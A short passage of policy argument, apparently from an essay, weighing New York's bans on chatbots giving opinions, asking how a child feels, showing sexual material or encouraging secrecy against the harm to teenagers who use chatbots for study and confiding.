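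The danger is real for a teenager who uses a chatbot to study, and greater for one who has nobody else to confide in. It is a much stronger argument against New York's bans on chatbots giving opinions or asking how a child feels than against its bans on sexual material or encouraging secrecy, because a provider can remove sexual material and encouragement of secrecy without making the chatbot worse at helping with schoolwork or less able to ask a frightened child what has happened.
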